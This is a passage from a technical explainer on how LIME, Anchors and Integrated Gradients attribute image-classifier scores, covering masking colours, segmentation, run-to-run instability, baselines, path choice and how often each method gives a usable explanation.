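When fair coin tosses decide which regions are hidden, LIME therefore gives identical region weights to a detector that needs all eight regions and a detector that needs just one, whichever it is. Only the intercept differs, at about −0.03 for the first and 0.96 for the second, and the usual picture doesn't show it. Anchors gives the first detector a rule of eight regions and the second an empty rule. To tell the two apart with LIME, a user has to check the intercept or mask the highlighted regions one at a time.

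### Regions that match their replacement

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out LIME's weights for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results. Write ξᵤ for the value of pixel u in the original image, ξ̄ᵤ for its replacement value and λᵤ for its coefficient (this λ has nothing to do with the ridge penalty). The weight of region j is then

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ),

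summed over the pixels u in that region. The bandwidth drops out. For smooth networks, which are roughly linear between the image and its replacement, this makes LIME's weights resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel.

If every pixel in a region already has its replacement colour, every bracket in the sum is zero, so the region gets a weight of zero however large the coefficients are. As with Anchors, this holds for any classifier, because masking such a region leaves the image unchanged. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, the classifier had its largest coefficients in the lower right corner of a digit image. Both the corner and its replacement colour were black, so LIME gave the corner a weight of zero.

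By default, LIME masks a region by replacing its pixels with their average colour. The differences between the pixels and that average add up to zero, so if the classifier gives every pixel in the region the same coefficient, the region's weight is exactly zero, even if its contrast is high. A classifier that relies on a region's overall brightness or greenness will therefore appear not to use that region, because LIME's default masking can only reveal dependence on detail within a superpixel.

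In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves looked for this failure in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Chaves inspected 5,500 of them by eye and ran LIME on about 100 that looked vulnerable. A second, automated search selected the 300 images that differed least from their fully masked versions. The two searches found 12 clear failures. These show that the failure happens on real photographs but not how often, because Chaves selected the candidates for their vulnerability and judged the explanations by eye.

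In one of the 12, a tarantula sits on a pale background and fills a single superpixel. Masking fills that superpixel with its own average colour, which is nearly black, so the masked version still looks like a spider and "tarantula" remains among the classifier's top five labels. LIME's explanation leaves the spider out. When Chaves filled the superpixel with the average colour of its neighbours instead, the spider labels disappeared from the top five.

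Chaves tried several other replacement colours on all 12 images:

| Replacement colour | Images improved, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Chosen by hand to match the background | 11 |
| Median colour of the superpixels along the image's border | 11 |
| Median colour of the pixels along the border | 10 |
| Average colour of the neighbouring superpixels | 10 |
| Median colour of all the superpixels | 9 |
| Average colour of the whole image | 9 |

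Even the hand-picked colour failed on a photograph of a sticking plaster, because a plaster-shaped patch looks like a plaster in any colour. The images in the table are ones on which the default fails, so the table doesn't show that the alternatives are better in general. Using a single fill colour also moves the blind spot to regions that already have that colour.

Black has the same problem. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, cites earlier warnings that black can be a poor way to represent missing information in some domains. Calm water looks dark on radar, so painting a region black may add evidence of a flood. Running LIME with two very different replacement colours is an easy check, since a region that matches one is unlikely to match the other.

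### Where the cuts fall

The shape detector's weights depend on p, which depends as much on the segmentation as on the classifier. If the whole shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If a boundary moves so that a few pixels of the shape fall into a neighbouring superpixel, both superpixels get 0.5. Each further superpixel that the shape touches halves the weights, however small the overlap.

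Coarse regions avoid this dilution, but they may lump the evidence together with irrelevant surroundings. Telnoff and colleagues found such a case in their scanned documents, where many pages carry identification codes that reveal the document's class. Classifiers are known to exploit these codes. When the regions were boxes around the text, LIME gave the code the highest weight in 15 of the 60 documents they examined. When the regions came from SLIC, a common algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and position, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Because they picked the 15 documents by the success of the text boxes, the comparison excludes any codes that SLIC found and the boxes missed. Still, a user who relied on SLIC could easily have overlooked the shortcut.

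The explanations were also compared on three measures, including rank agreement and insertion. Rank agreement compares the rankings from repeated runs. Insertion starts from a fully masked page and restores regions in order of weight, and a high figure means the classifier's score recovers quickly.

| Regions | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
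| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The plain grid gave the most repeatable explanations, probably because 16 weights are easy to estimate, but the text boxes did better on insertion. So stability alone is a poor reason to choose a segmentation. Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC, but its explanations were less stable and recovered the score far more slowly. Its R² was probably higher because a regression with many regions can fit part of the noise.

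Photographs have no obvious equivalent of text boxes. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) builds regions from the classifier by clustering the values its inner layers compute at each position. In one photograph of a car, algorithms that follow visible edges made separate regions from parts of a person standing next to it, although the classifier had no class for people. Clustering grouped the person with the car's wheels. The method needs access to the network's internals, which LIME otherwise does not need. The clustering also starts from random values, so the regions can change from run to run.

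*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) started from RISE, a related method that averages many random masks, and varied its components separately. The choice of segmentation had a significant effect on the paper's quality measure, while the formula for turning scores into attributions had little effect. The experiments didn't start from LIME, but the result suggests that someone with a poor LIME explanation should try a different segmentation before a different regression.

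### Different weights on a second run

Each run of LIME draws new perturbed copies of the image, so the weights change. Unless the user fixes a random seed, the code also gives quickshift a new seed each time, so the regions may shift slightly too.

The largest weights are often stable despite this. Chaves ran the standard package and a separate implementation on a photograph that Inception-V3 labels "lion" with a probability of 0.36. Both ranked the same six superpixels highest, in the same order, and gave the first one weights of 0.075 and 0.069. They ranked different patches of background seventh. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a larger test, with ten runs on each of 100 images and a fixed segmentation. For the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, LIME's rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.889, where 0 means no agreement between runs and 1 means identical rankings.

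*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports much worse results. They explained one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes with ten random seeds and used the Jaccard index to compare the top 20 superpixels across seeds. LIME scored only about 0.4 at a bandwidth of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 copies. Two random choices of 20 out of 60 superpixels would score about 0.2. R² was close to zero, which means the surrogate predicted almost the same score for every copy.

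They trace this to tiny sample weights. In their formula, a copy with s masked superpixels has the sample weight exp(−s/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.25, masking one superpixel reduces this weight to about 10⁻⁷, and masking 10 of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The classifier's scores then barely affect the fit, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks all the region weights towards zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes the same effect for tabular data when the bandwidth is small.

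However, that formula uses Euclidean distance, while the reference code for images defaults to cosine distance, which gives a half-masked copy a sample weight of 0.5. With 1,000 such copies, the ridge penalty shrinks the region weights by only about 1%, which is why Garreau and Mardaoui could leave it out of their analysis. The GLIME figures therefore probably describe LIME with a different distance measure or a very narrow bandwidth, not the results most users of the package get. Anyone who changes these settings should check that the sample weights are still well above zero.

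Tan and colleagues propose to build locality into the sampling, so that every copy counts equally. One version masks fewer superpixels, and another adds random noise to the image, so it needs no replacement colour. Both gave stable rankings with 200 to 400 copies, but the masking version's stability may come from its formula. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 0.9999999 at σ = 0.25. If they applied it as written, 400 copies of an image with 60 superpixels would almost always be 400 copies of the untouched photograph, and runs on identical data agree perfectly whatever the classifier does. Wider bandwidths avoid this problem, but they also remove most of LIME's instability.

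Telnoff and colleagues found a low agreement of 0.43 with quickshift, which they attribute to the number of regions, since each extra region adds a weight to estimate from the same copies. Tiny sample weights can't explain the low agreement, because the ridge penalty was set to zero. Their measure also ranks all the regions, including the many whose true weight is near zero and whose order is mostly chance. The high and low figures are therefore compatible, because a few dominant regions usually rank highest in each run while the order further down changes.

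Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean error either. The detector with p = 8 has eight equally important regions, but the display shows only five. Two error-free runs would share about three of their five regions on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.47. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out that users who see explanations change can't tell whether the explainer or the model is responsible. Averaging the weights over several runs and checking their spread partly resolves this. If the spread is as large as the weights themselves, the ranking is noise. If several regions have similar averages well above the spread, they are probably tied.

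More realistic masking doesn't make LIME more stable. *Inpainting Insights* tested two variants that use an image-generating model to paint over the masked regions, which should help with cases like the tarantula. Plain LIME scored 0.889 for agreement between runs, the newer variant, LILI, scored 0.852, and the older one, LIME-G, scored 0.723. LILI's loss of stability is small, so it may still be worth using when the default colour leaves the object visible.

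### A poor fit behind a confident picture

A linear surrogate can't represent regions that matter only in combination. For the detector with p = 8, the surrogate gives the original image a score of 0.035, but the true score is 1. Surrogates for real networks can also give impossible scores. In Chaves's lion example, the package's intercept was −0.15, so the surrogate assigned a negative probability to the fully masked photograph.

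The LIME package computes R² and stores it with the explanation, but the function that draws the picture returns only the image and the highlighted area, so users have to look up R² themselves. With 60 regions and 1,000 copies, a regression on pure noise has an R² of about 0.06, so a value near that is no evidence of any fit. The ranking can still be right when R² is low, as with the p = 3 detector, where R² is only 0.43 although the regions are exactly right. But the weights then can't be read as the amounts by which the score would fall if each region were hidden.

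LIME's display also doesn't show the size of the weights. It highlights up to five superpixels with positive weights, and the default minimum weight is zero, so a superpixel with a weight of 0.0001 looks the same as one with 0.3. When the weights are pure noise, about half of them are positive, so an image with 60 superpixels will practically always have five to highlight. The display is blank only if no weight is positive, for example because the score never changes. LIME users therefore almost never see an empty display, which serves as a warning in Anchors.

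Suppose the shape covers 12 of the detector's 20 regions. In nearly four runs out of five, no masked copy shows the whole shape, and the only copy with an output of 1 is the unmasked image. Every region then gets a weight of roughly 0.002 at large bandwidth, and accidents of sampling decide which five the user sees. Nothing in the picture distinguishes this from the easy case, where the highlighted regions include the three that the detector needs. (Even there the display may add two irrelevant regions, since it has five places to fill and small errors push some zero weights above zero.)

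Users can also display positive and negative regions together, in different colours. The developers of VisuaLIME, an alternative package, call this colouring somewhat misleading because its strength depends on the brightness of the original pixels, not on the weight. A bar chart of all the weights, with their spread over several runs, avoids these problems but doesn't show the weights on the photograph itself.

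Users can misread even a large, stable weight from a well-fitting surrogate. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) covers suppressors, features that carry no information about the label themselves but help the model cancel out noise in another feature. For example, a classifier might subtract the brightness of the background from the brightness of an object to correct for the lighting. If masking makes the background darker, the classifier subtracts less and its score rises, so LIME gives the background a negative weight. This weight is faithful to the classifier, which does use the background, but a user could easily take it to mean that the background is evidence against the label.

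## How does Integrated Gradients share out a score, and when is its map blank or misleading?

Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. It doesn't fit a surrogate or search for a rule, so with a fixed baseline every run gives the same map. Its failures come from the baseline and from how the score changes between the baseline and the image.

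Let F be the score of one class, x the image, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way along the straight line from x′ to x. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to pixel i along the line. Multiplying this slope by the change in the pixel's value gives the pixel's contribution to the score.

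In practice, software averages the slope over m points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + αₖ(x − x′)).

Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps, usually 20 to 300, and take the gradient at the end of each step, so αₖ = k/m. Taking it at the midpoint is usually more accurate.

Completeness, the property that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), has a short proof. Write h(α) for the score at the point a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

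h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of all the attributions and the left-hand side into h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). So if the model scores "beagle" at 0.90 on a photograph and 0.02 on the black baseline image, the attributions add up to 0.88.

### Why the gradient at the image isn't enough

The gradient at the image alone would take much less computation, but it can be zero for a pixel that the score depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u), a standard building block of neural networks, equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1, so its gradient is zero for any x above 1.

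With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, f(x) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and stays at 1 over the second. The gradient at 2 is 0, so the plain gradient gives x no share of the score, although f would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope along the path, ½, by the change in x, 2. This gives x a share of 1, which is the whole difference between f(2) and f(0).

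The scores of real image networks flatten in the same way, an effect called saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the score of an Inception-V4 network along the path. The score rises early and then barely changes, and the gradient at the photograph is taken on the flat part.

### The axioms and the disputed uniqueness result

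Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues list several axioms that an attribution method should satisfy:

- **Sensitivity.** If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this in the example above.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are built inside.
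- **Dummy.** A pixel that the score never depends on gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues in two steps that its axioms lead to Integrated Gradients. A path method does the same calculation as Integrated Gradients but can follow a straight or curved route from the baseline to the image. Citing a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, the paper first states that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It then argues that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

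Both steps have gaps. In the economic theorem, costs never fall when someone demands more, but a classifier's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that this difference makes the first claim false. Paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, although the theorem excludes them. The claim can be repaired by adding an axiom that forbids negative attributions when moving pixels from the baseline towards the image never lowers the score.

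The second gap is that the symmetry axiom applies only to pixels with equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, built a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They called it artificial and saw no reason to use it. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a practical method with a curved path and includes a proof that the method also preserves symmetry.

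Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved repaired versions of the uniqueness result, with amended axioms, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. In one version, among methods that use a single path without doubling back, Integrated Gradients is the only one that preserves symmetry and is unaffected by a change in an input's units. The amended axioms determine how to divide a score difference once someone has chosen a baseline, but not which baseline to choose.

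Methods that average over several paths can also satisfy the original axioms but give different answers. For the score min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. But if x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two regions, blacking out either one brings the score to 0, so a region with zero attribution can still be necessary to the score.

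### The shape detector

The on/off shape detector scores 1 on its image and 0 on a black baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the image, all the shape pixels brighten until the last one passes the threshold and the output jumps to 1. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so every attribution is zero and the map is blank. The attributions should add up to 1, the difference between the two scores, but the completeness proof fails here because integrating the gradient misses the jump.

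Completeness can fail even when the score is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which is the condition Sundararajan and colleagues set. Lerma and Lucas point to Cantor's staircase, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 without a jump but is flat almost everywhere. Their proof of completeness requires a limit on how steep the score can be, which common networks have, and a gradient at almost every point of the path. The second requirement fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are always tied and the gradient never exists. Software still returns numbers in this case, but they depend on how it handles ties.

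The smooth detector has no such problem. Its score is the product of the brightnesses of the p shape regions. At a fraction α of the way along the path, every region has brightness α, so the slope for each shape region is the product of the other p − 1 brightnesses, αᵖ⁻¹. Its attribution is therefore

∫₀¹ αᵖ⁻¹ dα = 1/p.

Regions outside the shape all get 0. With p = 3, each shape region gets 0.333, compared with 0.25 from LIME at large bandwidth. With p = 8, each gets 0.125, compared with 0.0078 from LIME. Integrated Gradients does much better here because it dims all the regions together, whereas LIME's random masking almost always destroys the shape.

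However, a detector that needs only any one of the eight regions gets the same map, just as it got the same region weights from LIME. Its score is 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − b₈), so the slope for each region is (1 − α)⁷, which also integrates to 1/8.

A plot of the score along the path does separate the two detectors. Halfway along, the detector that needs all eight regions scores 0.004 and the detector that needs at least one scores 0.996. The map's gradients are computed at the same points, so the plot takes almost no extra computation.

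### Models without useful gradients

Any model whose output changes only in steps has the same problem as the on/off detector. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Their scores are piecewise constant, so Integrated Gradients can't be applied to them. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, but a system that feeds a network's output into a tree ensemble would still give a blank map.

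An extension of Integrated Gradients keeps the straight-line path and assigns each jump in the output to the features that cause it. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) divides a jump by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could cross it. For the on/off detector with equally bright shape regions, all p regions cross the threshold together, and only the last region in any order changes the output. Each region comes last equally often, so each gets 1/p, as with the smooth detector. If one region is dimmer than the rest, it crosses last and gets the whole score.

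Users may not notice that a map is nearly blank, because heat maps often use a colour scale based on their own largest values. For instance, Sturmfels and colleagues drew the absolute attributions and capped them at the 99th percentile. On such a scale, a map of tiny rounding errors can look as bright as a map of real contributions. Printing the sum of the attributions next to the map avoids this.

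### Pixels that match the baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get an attribution of zero, however much the classifier relies on them. Sturmfels and colleagues show this on a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts are missing from the map. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, found the same with black jets, the objects the network had classified.

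The problem is easy to calculate for a detector of a black bird against a bright sky. Its score is s · (1 − b), where s is the brightness of the sky and b is the brightness of the bird. The photograph has s = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 1. Making the sky black or the bird white would bring the score to 0.

| Baseline | Sky | Bird | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 1 |
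| Average over black and white | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average over random greys | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

With the black baseline, only the sky changes along the path, so it gets all the attribution. The white baseline gives it all to the bird instead. Both maps satisfy completeness exactly. The last row uses random greys, drawn independently for the sky and the bird, with an average brightness of ½. Their average score is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide between the two regions.

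If the detector ignored the sky and scored 1 − b, the black baseline would score 1 as well. The map would then be blank, and its values would still add up correctly, to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which would rule out this case but not the one in the first row of the table. They also warn that a low score isn't enough. Changing a picture of a microscope very slightly can produce an image with a near-zero "elephant" score, and a map that uses this image as its baseline may show traces of the microscope.

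It's debatable whether the zeros for black pixels are errors. If black stands for absence, a black pixel is absent from both the input and the baseline, so it has nothing to contribute. But few users who ask why a network recognised a killer whale mean to exclude the whale's black parts.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a single-colour baseline. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids the zero attributions, but it represents missing information poorly because it contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it gives low attributions to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise avoids this bias, but some of its pixels will match the image by chance, so Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging the maps from several noise images. The simplest precaution for black objects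 is to run the method with both black and white baselines and compare the maps.

### A steep stretch between the samples

The sum over m points can miss a part of the path where the score changes. Suppose the score is 0 for the first half of the path, rises evenly to 1 between 50% and 51% of the way along, and stays there. With 20 midpoints, the samples nearest the rise are at 47.5% and 52.5%. All 20 gradients are zero, so the map is blank even though the exact attributions add up to 1.

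The completeness check, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, reveals the error because the attributions add up to 0 while the two scores differ by 1. Using more points corrects it.

| Midpoints | Samples in the steep stretch | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 |

With 70 midpoints, one sample lands in the steep stretch, where the score rises at a rate of 100 per full path. That sample is counted as 1/70 of the path, although the stretch covers only 1/100, so the sum is too high.

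Milder versions of this error occur easily. Half of the smooth detector's rise with p = 8 happens in the last 8% of the path. Taking the gradient at the end of each of 20 steps gives a sum of 1.21, while using the midpoints gives 0.994.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the map is faithful, because it tests only the total. Moving the whole score of 1 from the shape regions to a patch of background would leave the total unchanged. Errors in the numerical sum can also cancel. If one region raises the score by 1 between 50% and 51% of the path and another lowers it by 1, their exact attributions are +1 and −1. A sum with 20 midpoints misses this interval and gives both regions 0, but the total is still correct at 0. Even with exact arithmetic, two reasonable baselines can give opposite maps, as the bird example shows.

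### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated Gradients includes the steep part of the path, which the plain gradient misses, but also the flat part, where the score barely changes. At each step of the flat part, the contributions of all the pixels add up to about zero, but individual contributions can still be large. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the map comes from the flat part. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the study split each path at the point where the score had completed 90% of its change, and computed a separate map for each part.

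| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split along the path | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Magnitude of the flat part's map relative to the rising part's | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Faithfulness measure, rising part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness measure, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness measure, flat part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The faithfulness measure compares how the score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first with how it falls when the lowest-ranked are removed first, and higher is better. For all three networks, the flat part contributed 10% of the score change but most of the map's magnitude, and it made the pixel ranking worse. Maps made from the rising part alone also changed less when Miglani and colleagues added slight noise to the image.

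A second map that leaves out the flat part of the path is therefore worth looking at, but not everything in the flat part is noise. One example is the classifier from the previous section that corrects for the lighting by subtracting the background's brightness. Its score stays flat as the object and the background brighten together along the path, although it uses both. Leaving out the flat part would remove the object and the background from the map along with the noise.

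The map can also depend on whether the score is a logit or a probability, even with the same image and baseline. The gradient of a probability S, taken after the last rescaling step, includes the factor S(1 − S), which approaches zero as S approaches 1. This can suppress noise from the flat part of the path when the prediction is confident, but not when the probability levels off at a middling value.

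Other remedies change the path or how its parts are weighted. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives more weight to the part where the score changes quickly, and *IG2* (2024) builds a path that leaves the flat area sooner.

### Do curved paths give better maps?

Taking a different path between the same endpoints can't change the total attribution, but it can change how that total is divided. For the smooth detector with p = 2, the score is b₁b₂. If the path brightens region 1 completely before region 2, the score doesn't change until region 2 brightens, so region 2 gets the whole score. The opposite order gives it all to region 1, and the straight line gives each region ½. Lerma and Lucas show that, on a plot of b₂ against b₁, the attributions to regions 1 and 2 are the areas below and above the path, respectively. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, all paths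 give the same map.

Salek and Enguehard blame inflated attributions on paths that cross steep parts of the score. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, fits the path to the classifier so that it avoids these parts as far as possible. They tested it on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset with a ConvNeXt network and a black baseline. On one measure, the average drop in the class probability after masking the top-ranked pixels, the geodesic paths scored 0.27, the straight line 0.21 and a random ranking 0.16. The gain is sizeable, but it comes from one network and a small sample without confidence intervals, and each map took about 14 minutes.

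They also tested the method on points from two interlocking crescents. The version they used for photographs scored 0.504, slightly above the straight line's 0.487 but below the 0.520 for blanking out one feature at a time. A more exact version, which isn't practical for images, scored 0.531.

The theory behind the method is less convincing, because one of its theorems can't be right as stated. Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom that attributions must not cancel, so their absolute values must add up to the absolute score difference. Their theorem says that a path method satisfies this axiom if and only if its path is a geodesic, meaning a shortest path when length measures how much the score changes along the way. The score 2x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), is a counterexample. The straight line is a geodesic here because the score rises steadily along it, but every path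 gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the score difference is 1. The axiom would also forbid any negative attribution when the score rises, even for a pixel that counts against the label.

Other recent methods use image generators to keep the intermediate images realistic. Running a generator backwards turns the photograph into an image of noise, which becomes the baseline, and the images in between form a curved path. This changes both the baseline and the path, so either could explain a better map. To separate the two effects, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, replaced the baseline and the path one at a time for each of two generators. They used 3,500 photographs from three datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures.

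| Simpler version compared with the more complex one | Diffusion generator: better / no clear difference / worse | PixelDiT generator: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line instead of the curved path, same baseline | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Another photograph's noise baseline instead of its own, straight lines | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Fresh random noise and a straight line instead of the whole generator | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

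Each cell covers 48 statistical tests. The curved path clearly hurt results with the diffusion generator. With PixelDiT it won slightly more tests than it lost, but six of its 13 wins were on a single measure. Random noise did at least as well as either generator in nearly all the tests, so the benefit over a black baseline apparently comes mostly from using noise.

Averaging the maps from 16 random noise images worked best, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. Its average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.090, compared with 0.264 for the black baseline. Its average insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.458, compared with 0.277 for the black baseline. It also beat an average over 16 curved paths from one noise image in 40 of 48 tests.

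Part of the noise baseline's lead over the black one may come from the tests themselves. To remove a pixel, Kavak and Wachinger replaced it with the dataset's average colour, which is much closer to the middle of their noise than to black. The tests therefore measure nearly the same thing as Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline, whereas a black baseline makes it measure something different. This doesn't affect the comparison between straight and curved paths with the same baseline, and that comparison is the best evidence that generators aren't worth the trouble here.

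### What a pixel's value says about changing it

A positive attribution from Integrated Gradients doesn't reliably mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a zero doesn't reliably mean that changing the pixel would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. SHAP, a popular method based on the same theory as Shapley–Shubik, is another such method.

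Integrated Gradients can give a pixel the same attribution for two classifiers even when brightening it would raise one score and lower the other. Suppose an image has a single pixel, with brightness 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the image. One classifier's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 over that range and keeps rising beyond it. Another's rises from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls to 0.4 at 0.8 and keeps falling. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is 0.4 in both cases. With many pixels, linearity allows the same construction for one pixel at a time.

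A user might have a rule for deciding from the attribution which of two behaviours the classifier shows near the image. One measure of the rule is its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true plus its worst-case chance when the second is true. A coin toss gives a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a higher total, provided the classifier can be any member of a rich enough family. Neural networks of moderate size form such a family, because they can combine any behaviour near the image with whatever behaviour further away makes the attributions equal.

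This is a worst case, which trained networks might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images, including handwritten digits. Using 20 test images per network, they tested how well each method predicted two things about sampled pixels: whether raising or lowering the pixel would increase the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients did little better than chance with either of two baselines. On images, the plain gradient and a version of LIME that adds noise to individual pixels also did little better than chance. That version has little in common with LIME on superpixels, so we can infer little from its result about the method in the previous section.

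The map is still useful despite the theorem. For the smooth shape detector, Integrated Gradients finds exactly the right regions, and its values describe how the score changes between the baseline and the image. It is a mistake to use those values to judge the effect of small changes near the image.

A more direct way to answer that question is to make the change and run the classifier again. For the black bird, painting the bird white and looking at the new score takes one run and shows that the bird matters. A guarantee takes many more runs. For a watermark of ten pixels and a classifier with a known limit on how steeply its output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%.

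## How often does each method give a usable explanation?

All three methods return some output, usable or not, for close to 100% of images. Anchors can always return a rule that includes the whole image, LIME's ridge penalty ensures its regression has a solution, and Integrated Gradients always produces an array of numbers. Only a crash, a time limit or a limit on rule length can prevent an output.

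The explanation rate, the share of images with an informative output, is more useful but harder to measure, because each output format needs its own test of what counts as informative.

### A test for each format

The following tests are one reasonable choice.

| Method | The output passes if |
|---|---|
| Anchors | The rule contains at least one superpixel and at most a third of them, and its estimated precision meets the threshold |
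| LIME | Over ten runs, R² averages at least 0.2, and at least one superpixel has a positive average weight more than three times its standard deviation between runs |
| Integrated Gradients | The attributions add up to within 5% of the score difference between image and baseline, and that difference is at least half of the image's score |

*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) also rules out empty rules, defining an anchor as a non-empty set of words. The LIME test uses the spread of the weights, not whether the same five superpixels rank highest in every run, because equally important regions swap places between runs. Integrated Gradients needs the second condition because a blank map passes the completeness check whenever the image and the baseline have the same score.

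The cutoffs are judgement calls, so a study should report the rate at several of them. The next table shows how much the rate depends on the cutoff for the shape detectors. LIME uses 1,000 copies and a large bandwidth, and Integrated Gradients uses the smooth detectors with 20 midpoints.

| Detector | Anchors | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all 3 shape regions, 10 regions in total | Pass: 3 superpixels (30%) | Pass: R² 0.43, weights about 16 times their spread | Pass: sum 0.999 |
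| Needs all 8 shape regions, 20 in total | Fail: 8 superpixels (40%) | Fail: R² 0.03 | Pass: sum 0.994 |
| Needs any 1 of 8 shape regions, 20 in total | Fail: empty rule | Fail: R² 0.03 | Pass: sum 0.994 |

The correct eight-region rule would pass if the limit for Anchors were half of the superpixels. If Integrated Gradients took its gradients at the end of each step, the sum for the second detector would be 1.21, and the map would fail until the user added steps.

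Integrated Gradients passes its test all three times, even though its maps for the last two detectors are identical. Its test is also the easiest to pass, because the completeness check covers only the sum of the attributions. The explanation rate therefore measures how often a method avoids a detectable failure, and one method may have a higher rate only because its test is easier.

### Applying one explanation to other cases

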